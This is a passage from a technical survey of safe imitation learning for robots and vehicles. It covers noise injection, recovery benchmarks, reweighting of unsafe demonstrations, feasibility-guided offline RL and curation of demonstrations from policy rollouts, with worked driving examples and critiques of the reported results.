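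The SAFE-GIL paper also compares its method with a safety filter, which overrides the cloned policy when a failure is close. On the runway, a filter given the exact position kept the aircraft from leaving the runway, but the cloned policy could not bring it back to the centreline. When the filter had to estimate the position from the camera, it intervened too late. On the quadrotor, the filter allowed collisions in 40% of runs in one layout because its model ignored the delay between a command and the drone's response. The filter relies on this model to prevent crashes. SAFE-GIL used the same simplified model only to choose disturbances during data collection, so an error in the model makes its training examples less well targeted.

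### When random noise is enough

Random noise did little to prevent collisions in these tests, but Zhang and colleagues prove that it can keep an imitator close to the expert's path. Their result covers systems that may be unstable without a controller. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that the expert's undisturbed runs may not be enough to train an imitator for such systems.

Zhang and colleagues' procedure collects all the data before training begins. In the version they analyse, random noise of limited size σ is added to the expert's commands in half of the runs, and the other half are undisturbed. As in DART, the dataset stores the commands without the noise. The imitator's squared deviation from the expert's trajectory is then at most CT/σ² times its total squared error on the collected data, where T is the number of steps and C is a constant. This factor grows linearly with the length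 of the task, which is far slower than exponential growth.

The noise works because it enters the system the same way the policy's own mistakes do. If the dynamics magnify a certain kind of steering error, they also magnify that kind of noise, so the recordings contain the most corrections where errors would grow fastest. Larger noise therefore helps, up to a limit that depends on how smooth the dynamics and the policies are. The undisturbed runs are necessary because noise shifts the average path of a nonlinear system. A policy trained only on disturbed runs can fit its data perfectly and still deviate from the expert's normal path.

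In the experiments, the experts were trained policies for simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, sufficiently strong noise performed as well as DAgger and DART, even though it needed only one round of data collection. On Humanoid, a walking robot, such noise was more reliable than either method, because DAgger's learned policies produced poor runs and DART shaped its noise too aggressively. At a noise level that changed each HalfCheetah command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, storing the noisy commands as labels ruined the policy, while storing the intended ones improved it.

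The theorem assumes that the expert eventually recovers from limited disturbances and that the dynamics are smooth, which excludes impacts. It therefore does not cover a road where noise can push the car to a point from which it can no longer stop in time. The focus on small deviations may also explain the difference from SAFE-GIL's results. With random noise, an imitator learns corrections near the expert's path, but if it has few demonstrations, it can make larger errors and end up beside an obstacle, where the noise seldom takes the expert.

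### How well robots recover from their own mistakes

In manipulation, many recoveries require more than returning to the expert's path. A robot that knocks over a bottle has to stand it up before pouring, a step that a normal demonstration of pouring does not include. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for measuring how well current robot policies handle such situations.

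In the benchmark, a state is a recoverable failure if the robot's own action caused it, the task is unfinished, continuing with the same plan would not finish it, and some other policy could. This definition concerns finishing the task rather than avoiding harm, so the benchmark excludes cases in which the robot is safe but has pushed a cup it needs out of reach, as well as cases in which it has broken something it needs. The scores therefore measure how policies behave when the task can still be finished, not how often they make finishing it impossible.

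To obtain realistic failures, Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran several robot policies on 130 simulated tasks. Most of these policies were vision-language-action models, which map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. A separate model, Qwen3.5-27B, located the failure in each video, and the simulator supplied the exact positions of the robot and objects at that moment. The model also assigned each failure to one of four levels, and human operators reviewed its labels. The resulting 2,178 scenarios differ in what the robot must do:

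- Level 1: repeat an action, such as a grasp that missed.
- Level 2: adapt the action, for instance by approaching a displaced object from another angle.
- Level 3: restore an object to a usable state before continuing.
- Level 4: repair something else in the scene, such as an obstruction that the robot has created.

A test restores the failure state, shifts the objects by up to 2 cm, and gives the policy 26 seconds to complete the original task. Half of the trials start with the gripper fully closed, which is unusual in the ordinary tasks and may partly explain a low score.

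OpenVLA-OFT, one of the six models tested, completed 97% of the ordinary tasks but only 23% of the recovery tests. Harder recoveries generally had lower success rates. On tasks that involve putting an object into a basket, the best scores at the four difficulty levels were 56%, 42%, 35% and 12%. On the largest group of tasks, no model solved any level 4 cases. Two models have identical scores at every level in that group, which may be a copying error in the results. Policies often did not check whether an action had worked. In one run, a robot missed a bowl and then carried its empty gripper to the plate.

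After a failure, shorter action chunks worked better because the robot could respond sooner to the changed scene. Success fell as the number of actions the robot executed between observations rose from 4 to 32.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues then had people demonstrate 3,184 recoveries and mixed them with the ordinary training data. For the model GR00T N1.5, success on the recovery tests rose from 17.8% to 21.2%, while success on ordinary tasks barely changed, from 86.5% to 87.2%. For OpenVLA-OFT, they report a rise from 20.8% to 25.4% on the recovery tests, but its scores on the four task groups before the extra training average 23.0%, not 20.8%, so the gain is 2.4 points. Its success on ordinary tasks fell slightly, from 97.1% to 96.6%.

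These gains are small for data that made up about 40% of the training images. OpenVLA-OFT had little room to improve on the ordinary tasks, but GR00T failed more than one in eight of them and still gained less than a point. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a policy must also recognise a failure during its own run, and that starting from a failed state does not teach this. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the recovery data, because the original training updated the whole model and the second training run kept the vision encoder fixed.

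### Practising recoveries in a digital twin

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate policy for recoveries. A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, first uses camera recordings to build a simulated copy of the robot's workstation, called a digital twin. It adjusts the twin until a replayed movement matches the real video. The agent then attempts the task in the twin, and its successful attempts become training data for the task policy. After a failed attempt, the agent diagnoses the problem, names the correction (such as "push the stuck ring down"), and develops a program that performs it. Successful corrections become training data for the recovery policy, which receives the correction's name as its instruction.

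On the real robot, a vision-language model monitors the task policy and calls the recovery policy when the scene needs repair. If the repair fails or no trained skill applies, a person demonstrates the recovery. After every round, each policy trains on its own successful runs and human demonstrations. This is a variant of DAgger in which the expert helps only after a failure instead of labelling every state.

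Across four tasks, including stacking rings and packing a pencil box, the mean success rate rose from 23.8% to 77.5% with DAgger fine-tuning and to 87.5% with the recovery skills switched on. Each rate comes from 80 trials, 20 per task, and an operator judged whether each trial succeeded.

The first rise is far too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear. Fine-tuning added successful runs and task demonstrations from the real robots, and Liu, Cheng and colleagues report no comparison with a policy trained on an equal amount of ordinary real-robot data. The second rise is eight more successes in 80 trials. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 22 percentage points, so the recovery skills may have made no difference. A fair test would also give the policy without recovery skills as much time to try again.

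On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, a person took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. With only seven episodes, the true takeover rate could still be as high as 35%. In a later session with four robots working at once, a person was in control for 11% of the total robot time.

Recova did better in simulation, where the coding agent's programs carried out the recoveries. The task policy was a version of MolmoAct2, which has published scores of 33.5% and 36.0% on two benchmarks when used alone. With the recovery programs, the success rates were 78.8% and 64.9%. The programs took over when the policy stalled or ran out of time, and they could finish the task themselves, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time and the second controller.

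### When there is no way back

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, counts unrecoverable task states as safety failures, along with injury and damage. Recovery data can help only before a robot enters such a state, and some of the most useful examples lie close to the boundary, where collecting them is most dangerous. If a disturbance leaves the car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, the best controller can still stop, because it needs 25 m. A human who takes 0.3 s to react travels 6 m before braking and has only 24 m left.

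DAgger has no safeguard against this, because the expert's labels do not affect the run that produced the states. Engineers can use a simulator or let a person take over during the run, but the person must act before the car crosses the boundary. DART reduces the danger by leaving the expert in control, although the noise it adds is no weaker near the wall. Zhang and colleagues limit the noise and assume the expert can recover from it. They also warn that random noise may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots.

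SAFE-GIL is riskier because it deliberately pushes the expert toward failure. It draws the disturbance limit at random, which avoids applying the strongest disturbance at every step, but the published procedure does not switch the disturbance off near the boundary. Ciftci and colleagues found that a disturbance above a certain strength can put the expert in states from which it may fail to recover. They suggest adding a safety filter during data collection. The value function could provide this filter, since it already marks the states where the best controller can no longer guarantee safety.

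The human operators in LIBERO-Recover and the coding agent in Recova practise in simulation, where breaking an object does no harm and the software can restore the scene. But a simulator does not reproduce every real contact, so Recova also collects data on physical robots. Every 10 seconds, its monitor checks whether to intervene. It typically needs another 4.5 seconds to answer, during which the task policy keeps acting. That is fast enough to deal with a ring stuck on a peg but far too slow to catch a falling glass. A human operator can take over at any time, but supervises four workstations at once.

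Recova also excludes the failed parts of its runs from the training data so that the policies do not copy them. If a robot drops and breaks a glass, it has no successful recovery to record, so the accident adds nothing to the training data that would make another less likely.

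## How can training data be reweighted away from unsafe behaviour?

Engineers often have a large set of recordings that mix good and bad behaviour, such as the logs of a thousand ordinary drivers. Behaviour cloning copies each about as often as it occurs. Deleting the bad runs would help, but it could also discard useful data, because a run with one mistake may contain hundreds of useful actions. Another option is to keep all the recordings and make some count for more in training.

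Weighted behaviour cloning multiplies the loss on each recorded step by a weight w(s, a). If π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action a in state s, training minimises

L(π) = −Σ w(s, a) · log π(a|s),

where the sum runs over all recorded steps. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary behaviour cloning, and a step with weight 0 has no effect. ALICE uses weights to correct for how often the learner visits each state, but here they express how desirable the recorded behaviour is.

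Suppose 100 recorded cars reach a junction, and 80 wait for a gap while 20 pull out in front of traffic. A clone that fits these data exactly pulls out in front of traffic 20% of the time. If each safe car has a weight of 0.9 and each unsafe car 0.2, the safe cars have a total weight of 72 and the unsafe cars 4, so the clone makes the unsafe choice 4/76, or 5.3%, of the time. The chance that it makes no unsafe choice at ten such junctions rises from 11% to only 58%.

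To raise that chance to 99%, the engineer would have to make the unsafe weight about 250 times smaller than the safe one. Such extreme weights help only if the engineer assigns nearly all of them correctly. If the engineer gives 19 of the 20 unsafe cars a weight of zero but mistakes the other for a safe car, the clone still has a 12% chance of making at least one unsafe choice over ten junctions.

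Weights also affect what the clone learns in a state only if the actions recorded there have different weights. The 20 cars that pulled out are now in the path of traffic, a state that none of the careful cars entered. Every action recorded there has the same weight of 0.2, so the weight cancels out and a flexible network copies the reckless drivers as closely as before. Reweighting makes the clone less likely to enter this state but does not teach it how to leave. Experiments with OASIS, a method that generates new training trajectories, confirm that reweighting also cannot supply safe behaviour that nobody recorded.

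The effect of reweighting also depends on the form of the policy. Suppose 100 recorded cars are 34 m from a wall and travelling at 20 m/s. Eighty brake at 6 m/s², which stops them in 33.3 m, and the other 20 do not brake. A policy that outputs a single deceleration and is trained on squared error learns the weighted average, 5.7 m/s². It needs about 35 m to stop, so it hits the wall every time. A policy that sampled one of the two recorded actions by weight would crash in one run out of 19.

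### Learning from examples of what to avoid

Methods for learning the weights differ mainly in the labels they require. Some of the easiest labels to collect mark a few non-preferred trajectories, such as recordings of cars running red lights, and the rest of the data can stay unlabelled.

SafeDICE, which Youngsoo Jang and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early method for this setting. It treats the unlabelled data as a mixture of preferred and non-preferred behaviour. Let d_U, d_N and d_pref be the frequencies of a state-action pair in the unlabelled data, the non-preferred data and the preferred behaviour. If a share p of the unlabelled steps is non-preferred, then

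d_pref = (d_U − p · d_N)/(1 − p).

At the junction, pulling out makes up 20% of the choices in the unlabelled data and 100% in the non-preferred data. With p = 0.2, its estimated frequency in the preferred behaviour is (0.2 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0, which is correct. If the engineer sets p to 0.1, the estimate is 0.11, so the clone pulls out one time in nine. With p = 0.3, the estimate is negative, which is impossible for a frequency.

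SafeDICE trains a classifier to distinguish labelled from unlabelled steps and calculates the ratio d_pref/d_U from its output. It then adjusts these ratios to fit the recorded dynamics, because a policy can only reach states that its earlier actions lead to. A harmless-looking step can therefore lose weight if it tends to lead to non-preferred behaviour. Behaviour cloning then uses the adjusted ratios as weights.

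Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, instead learn a cost ĉ(s, a) between 0 and 1 for every step, although the labels apply only to whole trajectories. They use multiple-instance learning, which trains a model on groups of examples, called bags, when only the label of the group is known. The training repeats these steps:

- Draw one bag of K trajectories from the non-preferred data and another from the unlabelled data.
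- Add up the estimated costs along each trajectory, giving later steps slightly less weight, and average the totals within each bag to get scores S_N and S_U.
- Adjust ĉ to reduce the loss −log(exp(S_N)/(exp(S_N) + exp(S_U))), which is small when the non-preferred bag has the higher score.

Ordinary driving appears in both bags, so raising its estimated cost increases both scores, but running a red light appears mostly in the non-preferred bag, so raising its cost widens the gap between the scores. The model can therefore learn which steps are risky without labels that identify them.

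Bags are useful because a single unlabelled trajectory may be non-preferred, which makes the comparison misleading. If a quarter of the unlabelled trajectories are preferred, a bag of eight has a 90% chance of containing at least one preferred trajectory. By Burnwal and colleagues' theorem, the non-preferred bag has the higher score with this probability if all non-preferred trajectories have similar costs. This assumption is strong because a single preferred trajectory in a bag of 128 lowers the average cost by less than 1%, which ordinary differences between non-preferred trajectories could easily hide. Large bags probably help mainly because their averages vary less, so a real difference between the two datasets is easier to detect.

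After learning the costs, SafeMIL gives each trajectory the weight exp(−C/β), where C is its total estimated cost and β controls how quickly the weight falls as C grows. With β = 0.5, as in the experiments, total costs of 0.05 and 0.8 give weights of about 0.9 and 0.2, the same as in the junction example.

All steps in a trajectory share one weight, which can suppress useful recoveries. If a driver drifts over a lane marking and steers back, the drift adds to the trajectory's cost, so the correction also loses weight. Burnwal and colleagues also tried weighting each step by 1 − ĉ(s, a), which would preserve a low-cost correction. Both schemes gave similar safety and return on the two tasks where they were compared.

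The SafeMIL experiments used six simulated tasks from DSRL, a public collection of datasets for safe reinforcement learning. In three tasks, robots must move as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit, and in the others, a small robot must avoid obstacles and hazard zones. Each task had 50 non-preferred and 200 unlabelled trajectories. The non-preferred ones had mean costs between 88 and 325, and the preferred ones between 10 and 16, so even the behaviour to be copied included some violations.

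Excess cost is the cost above that of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs. For a swimming robot, it was 10 for SafeMIL, 90 for plain behaviour cloning and 143 for SafeDICE. For a four-legged robot, it was 0.9, 39 and 41 respectively. On the Point-Circle2 task, however, SafeMIL had an excess cost of 39, while a simpler baseline that learns from comparisons between pairs of trajectories had 5.

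Burnwal and colleagues summarise these results as a median 3.7-fold improvement over the best baseline. This number is hard to interpret because it is based on ratios of excess costs, which can be zero or negative. On the Point-Button1 task, every method had a lower mean cost than the reference policy. SafeMIL's mean was 10 below the reference, but its average cost in the worst fifth of runs was 97 above the reference.

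### Penalising actions as well as copying them

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) criticises SafeDICE for assuming that every unlabelled trajectory has either a low or a high cost. Many real drivers fall between these extremes, such as those who occasionally follow too closely. OSIL also learns a cost for each step from non-preferred trajectories, but it compares individual stretches of trajectory rather than bags. An additional training objective gives nearby steps in the same trajectory similar internal representations.

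OSIL penalises unsafe actions during training instead of reweighting the data. It trains a second network, called a cost critic, to predict the total future cost of taking an action and then following the current policy. It then trains the policy by ordinary behaviour cloning plus a penalty proportional to this prediction. The penalty becomes stronger when the policy's actions have higher predicted costs than the recorded ones.

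This could help in a state that only reckless drivers reached, because the critic can score an action that none of them took above the actions they did take. But its prediction for that action is an extrapolation that the data cannot confirm.

On the same six tasks, OSIL's combined cost was nearly 2.8 times better than the best baseline's, although the baselines did not include SafeMIL. The cost rose without the objective that groups nearby steps. OSIL became less safe on Point-Circle2 as the number of non-preferred trajectories fell from 50 to 5, because fewer examples covered less of the behaviour to avoid.

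If engineers have both expert and undesirable demonstrations, they can use the two sets together. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, propose an objective that moves the policy toward the good data and away from the bad:

KL(d ‖ d_G) − α · KL(d ‖ d_B).

Here d, d_G and d_B describe how often the policy, the good demonstrations and the bad demonstrations visit each state-action pair. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another.

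Subtracting a divergence can make an objective hard to minimise, because the result may have many local minima. Hoang and colleagues prove that the objective stays convex if α is at most 1. Both divergences contain the convex term Σ d log d, so their difference contains (1 − α) times that term, and everything else is linear in d. Hoang and colleagues then learn a value for each action and use these values to weight behaviour cloning.

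With this objective, bad demonstrations can make the policy safer than the good drivers it imitates. Suppose that at a junction the good drivers pull out 5% of the time and the bad ones 80%. With α = 0.5, the best policy chooses each action in proportion to d_G²/d_B, so it pulls out only 0.07% of the time.

The same formula can also promote an action merely because it is absent from the bad data. Suppose the good drivers mount the pavement 1% of the time and the bad ones 0.01%, while the other frequencies stay about the same. The best policy would then mount the pavement 18% of the time. A learned classifier may smooth out such an extreme ratio, but an action's absence from a small set of bad demonstrations does not show that it is safe.

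### One careful demonstrator and one fast one

It may be easier to record one careful driver and one fast driver than to find someone who is both. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for such data. The method tries to match the fast demonstrations as closely as possible while using only state-action pairs that also occur in the careful ones, however rarely.

Suppose on an empty road the careful driver drives at 15 m/s 95% of the time and at 20 m/s the rest, while the fast driver nearly always drives at 20 m/s. Matching the habits of both drivers would shift the policy toward the slower speed. DexDICE only requires that the careful driver sometimes does what the policy does, so its ideal policy can drive at 20 m/s almost all the time.

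DexDICE cannot list every acceptable pair, so it trains a classifier to distinguish the careful demonstrations from a larger set of unlabelled ones. It then sets a threshold so that a share κ of the careful driver's steps (0.01 in the main experiments) falls below it, and treats any pair above the threshold as safe. A step's weight in behaviour cloning depends on how closely it resembles the fast driver's behaviour, whether it passes the threshold, and what is likely to follow it. All else being equal, passing the threshold multiplies the weight by e^λ, where λ is learned during training. The 250-fold ratio in the junction example would require a λ of about 5.5.

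Seo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an ideal policy that never leaves the estimated safe set never visits the unsafe region. The proof assumes that the careful demonstrations contain no unsafe steps and that the classifier separates safe from unsafe steps with little error. On 11 benchmark tasks, the chance that the classifier scored a random safe step above a random unsafe one ranged from 64% to 95%. These figures are well short of clean separation, although they also depend on how the test steps were labelled.

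The trained policy does not meet the theorem's main condition either. It draws its actions from a Gaussian distribution, so it can choose any action, including those outside the safe set. Replacing each proposed action with one inside the set reduces the problem, but some states may have no acceptable action.

The researchers also tested DexDICE on a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting two obstacles. A person drove the robot with a joystick to record 10 careful runs, 10 fast ones and 94 others. DexDICE reached the goal in all 10 trials, took 16.9 s on average and never came too close to an obstacle. A policy cloned from the careful runs alone took 36 s, reached the goal in 8 of 10 trials and was too close to an obstacle 3.8% of the time. Imitating only safe behaviour therefore did not keep the robot safe, as covariate shift would predict. With 10 trials, however, DexDICE's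 true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

### Weighting actions by whether failure is avoidable

FISOR (Feasibility-guided Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning) needs more detailed labels than these imitation methods. For every recorded step, it requires the reward and a number h(s) that is positive if the state violates a safety rule and zero or negative otherwise. In return, it can estimate which states still allow the policy to avoid a violation. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, define the value of a state as

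V(s) = min over policies of max over time of h(s_t).

V(s) is the worst violation that will occur from s onward under the best possible policy. If V(s) is positive, s is either already unsafe or irrecoverable. SAFE-GIL uses the same kind of reachability analysis with the sign reversed and a disturbance added.

FISOR estimates V from recordings, so it can only learn about escapes that appear in the data. For each recorded action, a network predicts Q(s, a), the worst violation that follows if the best policy takes over after that action. FISOR then fits V(s) to these predictions, penalising overestimates nine times as much as underestimates, which pushes V(s) toward the lowest Q among the recorded actions.

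Suppose half the drivers in a state escape with Q = −5 and the other half crash with Q = +5. The estimated V is −4, so FISOR correctly treats the state as recoverable. If only one driver in 20 escapes, the estimate is +1.8 and FISOR treats the state as irrecoverable, even though the data include an escape. When the two Q values have equal magnitude, the estimate is negative only if more than 10% of the recorded actions lead to an escape.

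The weights then depend on the region:

- Where a violation is still avoidable, an action that would make one unavoidable has weight zero. The other actions have larger weights if they lead to more reward.
- Where a violation is unavoidable, FISOR ignores the reward and gives larger weights to actions that make the violation less severe.

If h measures the speed of impact, then for a car 20 m from the wall at 20 m/s, full braking would have the largest weight because it reduces that speed to about 9 m/s. Unlike a single weight for a whole trajectory, these weights distinguish between actions in a state that only reckless drivers reached, so the policy can learn the least harmful of those drivers' responses.

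An ablation by Zheng and colleagues suggests that data from the unavoidable region is worth keeping. They effectively deleted it by setting all its weights to zero. On six tasks with a simulated car, the cost rose every time and exceeded the limit on five. On one task, it rose from 0.33 to 5.46 times the limit. In these tasks a car can drive into a hazard zone and out again, so the deleted data included examples of how to leave.

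Replacing V with an estimate of total future cost lowered the method's return on all eight tasks in the comparison. The total can never be negative, so a state counts as safe only if its estimate is exactly zero. Small network errors make that unlikely, so the altered method treated too many states as irrecoverable.

FISOR uses a diffusion model as its policy, which can represent several distinct responses to the same state without averaging them. With a Gaussian policy instead, the cost exceeded the limit on five of the six car tasks. During a run, FISOR also draws 16 actions from the policy and selects the one with the lowest Q, so its safety does not come from reweighting alone.

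Across 26 DSRL tasks, FISOR was the only method whose average cost stayed within the limit on every one. The limit was 10 per run on the nine Safety Gymnasium tasks and 5 on the others. FISOR aims for no violations, but its measured cost rounded to zero on only seven tasks. On a task where a car pushes an object, its average cost was 0.89 times the limit, or about nine per run. The added safety also reduced performance on some tasks. On the eight tasks from Bullet Safety Gym, another simulated benchmark, FISOR had a mean return of 0.39, compared with 0.72 for plain behaviour cloning, but behaviour cloning's average cost was more than ten times the limit.

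### Comparing methods with different labels

Seo and colleagues compared many of these methods on 38 DSRL tasks. The comparison included TraC, a method for safe reinforcement learning from recorded data, and DemoDICE-S, a variant of DexDICE that matches the careful driver's habits rather than only staying within that driver's range of behaviour. A method met the limit on a task if its average cost over five training runs did not exceed it.

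| Method | Labels used in training | Tasks within the cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Fast demonstrations | 5 of 38 |
| SafeDICE | Unsafe demonstrations | 18 of 38 |
| TraC | True reward and cost of each step | 30 of 38 |
| DexDICE, κ = 0.01 | Careful and fast demonstrations | 31 of 38 |
| DemoDICE-S | Careful and fast demonstrations | 32 of 38 |
| FISOR | True reward and cost of each step | 34 of 38 |
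| DexDICE, κ chosen afterwards | Careful and fast demonstrations | 36 of 38 |

SafeDICE exceeded the limit on 20 tasks. Seo and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the labelled unsafe data, which left some dangerous behaviour unmarked. But SafeDICE was not trained on the careful demonstrations that DexDICE learned from, so the comparison does not show which algorithm uses the same data better.

The DexDICE results in the last row also have an unfair advantage, because the researchers tried six values of κ for each task and selected one after seeing the costs and returns in the final evaluation. An engineer could not choose κ this way without first running the policies and observing their violations. The results for the fixed setting, which met the limit on 31 tasks, are a better estimate of how DexDICE would perform on a new task.

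With this fixed setting, DexDICE met the limit on one task fewer than DemoDICE-S but had higher mean returns, with 0.37 against 0.27 on Safety Gymnasium, 0.59 against 0.46 on Bullet Safety Gym and 0.50 against 0.33 on the driving simulator MetaDrive. FISOR met the limit more often than DexDICE but was more cautious, with a mean return of 0.27 on Bullet Safety Gym. Seo and colleagues say that TraC also sacrificed returns for safety, but on Bullet Safety Gym its mean return was 0.62, compared with 0.59 for DexDICE, and both met the limit on seven of the eight tasks.

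### Total cost or irrecoverable states?

A car 20 m from a wall at 20 m/s has no safety cost yet, so a method can recognise the danger only if it connects the state to the later crash. SafeMIL may do this indirectly, because its learned cost for this state will be high if only the crashed cars in the data passed through it. But its labels show only which trajectories were bad, not whether a better action was available. If most drivers also crashed from 30 m at the same speed, SafeMIL may assign a high cost to that state too, although full braking would still stop the car.

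OSIL's critic explicitly predicts total future cost, but it does so under the current policy, so a recoverable state can look dangerous if that policy handles it badly. SafeDICE also accounts for later steps, but it learns whether they resemble non-preferred behaviour, not whether they could be avoided.

DexDICE would exclude the state 20 m from the wall if the careful driver never entered it. This rule avoids irrecoverable states when the careful demonstrations contain none, but it also excludes many recoverable states that the driver had no reason to visit.

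Of these methods, only FISOR directly estimates whether a violation is still avoidable, but its published results do not show how accurate those estimates are. The benchmark comparisons all measure average cost, which does not separate brief contact with a hazard from violations that became unavoidable several steps earlier. A more direct test would use a planner with the simulator's true dynamics to search for a safe trajectory, both from states that FISOR classifies as irrecoverable and from states it classifies as recoverable.

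## How can a policy's own rollouts show which demonstrations to drop?

Reweighting relies on labels that mark unsafe or careful behaviour, but a demonstration that harms nobody can still produce a policy that crashes. Suppose a skilled driver approaches a wall at 20 m/s, brakes at the car's full 8 m/s² from 26 m away, and stops with 1 m to spare. A cautious driver at the same speed starts braking 60 m away, at 4 m/s². Both recordings have a safety cost of zero. An imitator whose braking is 5% too weak hits the wall at about 2 m/s if it copies the skilled driver, but stops about 7 m from the wall if it copies the cautious one.

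Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, describe the same problem in robot manipulation. Some people who teach a robot to put a spoon in a rack pick the spoon up by the edge of its bowl. The spoon is prone to slip when the policy tries the same grip, but a person reviewing the recordings can easily miss this because every demonstration succeeds. The policy's rollouts can reveal the problem because the policy fails more often when it tries a strategy it cannot reproduce.

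### Predicting success from the robot's state

Chen and colleagues' method, Demo-SCORE, uses these failures to filter the demonstrations:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations and save several checkpoints, which are copies of the policy at different stages of training.
2. Run each checkpoint and label every rollout as a success or a failure.
3. For each checkpoint except the last, train a small network on its rollouts to predict from a single state whether the run succeeds.
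4. Choose the network that best predicts the outcomes of the last checkpoint's rollouts.
5. Average this network's predictions over each demonstration, and drop the demonstration if the average is below a threshold.
6. Train a new policy on the remaining demonstrations.

The threshold is the network's average prediction over the rollouts it was trained on. Suppose the robot grips a spoon by the handle in half the rollouts and succeeds in 90% of them, and grips it by the bowl in the other half and succeeds in 30%. Once the robot holds the spoon, an accurate network predicts about 0.9 for the handle grip and 0.3 for the bowl grip, so the threshold is near 0.6 and the filter drops the demonstrations that use the bowl grip. Because the threshold is relative, the filter would also drop a strategy that works 85% of the time if the alternative works 95%.

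In a simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg, Chen and colleagues mixed human demonstrations with scripted ones in six different proportions. Demo-SCORE dropped between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture, and average success rose from 79.9% to 94.4%. The best alternative, which kept all the demonstrations and added the policy's successful rollouts, reached 88.2%. Without the check against a different checkpoint's rollouts, Demo-SCORE's average fell to 88.5%, because the network fitted the peculiarities of one set of rollouts.

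On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, success rose by 15 to 40 percentage points. Each policy had 30 trials, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. In a fifth task, the robot had to fill a cup with jellybeans, which the original policy never managed. Chen and colleagues scored the original policy's rollouts by the number of subtasks completed, and the policy trained on the filtered data finished the whole task 20% of the time.

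### Tracing an outcome back to the demonstrations

Demo-SCORE finds states that tend to occur in failed runs, but these states may not cause the failure. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how the policy's performance would change if a given demonstration counted for slightly more in training. It uses influence functions, which approximate the effect of a training example without retraining the model.

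Let J be the policy's expected return, where a successful run has a return of 1 and a failed run −1. If ε is a small extra weight on the training loss of demonstration ξ, the influence of that demonstration is

Ψ(ξ) = dJ/dε = −∇J · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(ξ).

- ∇ℓ(ξ) is the gradient of the loss on the demonstration. It gives the change in the policy's parameters that would make the policy fit this demonstration worse, so the minus sign reverses it.
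- H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. It measures how strongly the whole dataset resists each change in the parameters, and its inverse converts the gradient into the shift that retraining would produce.
- ∇J is the gradient of the expected return, which gives the effect of that shift on the success rate.

Suppose a policy has one parameter, its deceleration, and training minimises half the squared error. Nine demonstrations brake at 6 m/s² and one at 4 m/s², so the policy learns 5.8 m/s². H is 1, and the gradient of the loss on the 4 m/s² demonstration is 5.8 − 4 = 1.8. If each extra 1 m/s² of braking raises the expected return by 0.5, this demonstration has an influence of −0.5 × 1.8 = −0.9. It makes up a tenth of the data, so by the formula, dropping it should raise the expected return by 0.09. Retraining without it would give a deceleration of 6 m/s² and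 raise the expected return by 0.1.

No one can calculate ∇J directly for a real robot, because it depends on unknown dynamics. CUPID estimates it from rollouts using the same mathematics as policy-gradient reinforcement learning. For each action in a rollout, it calculates how much the action's probability would rise if each demonstrated step had more weight in training. It adds up these effects across a demonstration, multiplies the total by the rollout's return, and averages over all rollouts. A demonstration's score therefore rises if it encourages actions in successful runs and falls if it encourages actions in failed ones. The engineer then drops the k lowest-scoring demonstrations, but the method does not determine k.

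In the TuckBox task, a robot had to move a recycling bin under a shelf. The robot slid the bin into place in 80 demonstrations and picked it up and repositioned it first in another 40. Agia and colleagues then changed the distribution of weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable, and the original policy failed every time. Demo-SCORE needs both successes and failures, so it could not be used. CUPID could still rank the sliding demonstrations below the others because the sliding demonstrations had made the failed actions more likely. Policies trained on its selections succeeded in 84–88% of runs. CUPID could correct for the changed bin only because it had failed rollouts with that bin.

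Another task, Bookshelf, shows why a state associated with failure can be a misleading guide to which demonstrations to drop. The robot had to pull a book out vertically if another book lay on top of it and horizontally if not. Most of the demonstrations with a white background showed the horizontal motion, so the policy often used it whenever the background was white, even if this made the upper book fall. A classifier trained on the rollouts can associate failure with the stacked book, which is present when the robot fails, and drop the demonstrations that show how to handle it. CUPID traced the failures to horizontal pulls in front of a white background. The success rate rose from 44% to 84%, with 25 trials per policy.

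Agia and colleagues had only 25 rollouts from one checkpoint for each real task, so their version of Demo-SCORE couldn't compare checkpoints, which Chen and colleagues found important. But more checkpoints might not have helped on Bookshelf if the stacked book was linked to failure in all of them.

CUPID also raised success by an average of 38% on Figure-8, a task in which the robot ties a rope around a cleat. In simulation, the benefit of dropping data depended on the task. For a two-armed task called Transport, combining CUPID with a score for each demonstration's consistency worked best. This policy beat the published diffusion policy with less than a third of the 300 demonstrations. About 15% of the data was enough to lift a cube reliably, but in the square-nut task, removing almost any demonstration reduced success. The consistency score failed on TuckBox, where it penalised the more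 varied pick-and-place demonstrations that the robot needed.

### Comparing each step with its closest match

QoQ, which Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Quality over Quantity*, scores training data by its usefulness for predicting a small set of desirable trajectories, called the validation set. Let g(s, a) be the gradient of the log-probability of action a in state s, scaled to length 1. The score of a training step is

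score(s, a) = max over validation steps (s′, a′) of g(s′, a′) · g(s, a).

A high score means that learning the training step would also make the policy better at predicting at least one validation step. QoQ omits the matrix H, which takes a lot of compute to calculate for a large model.

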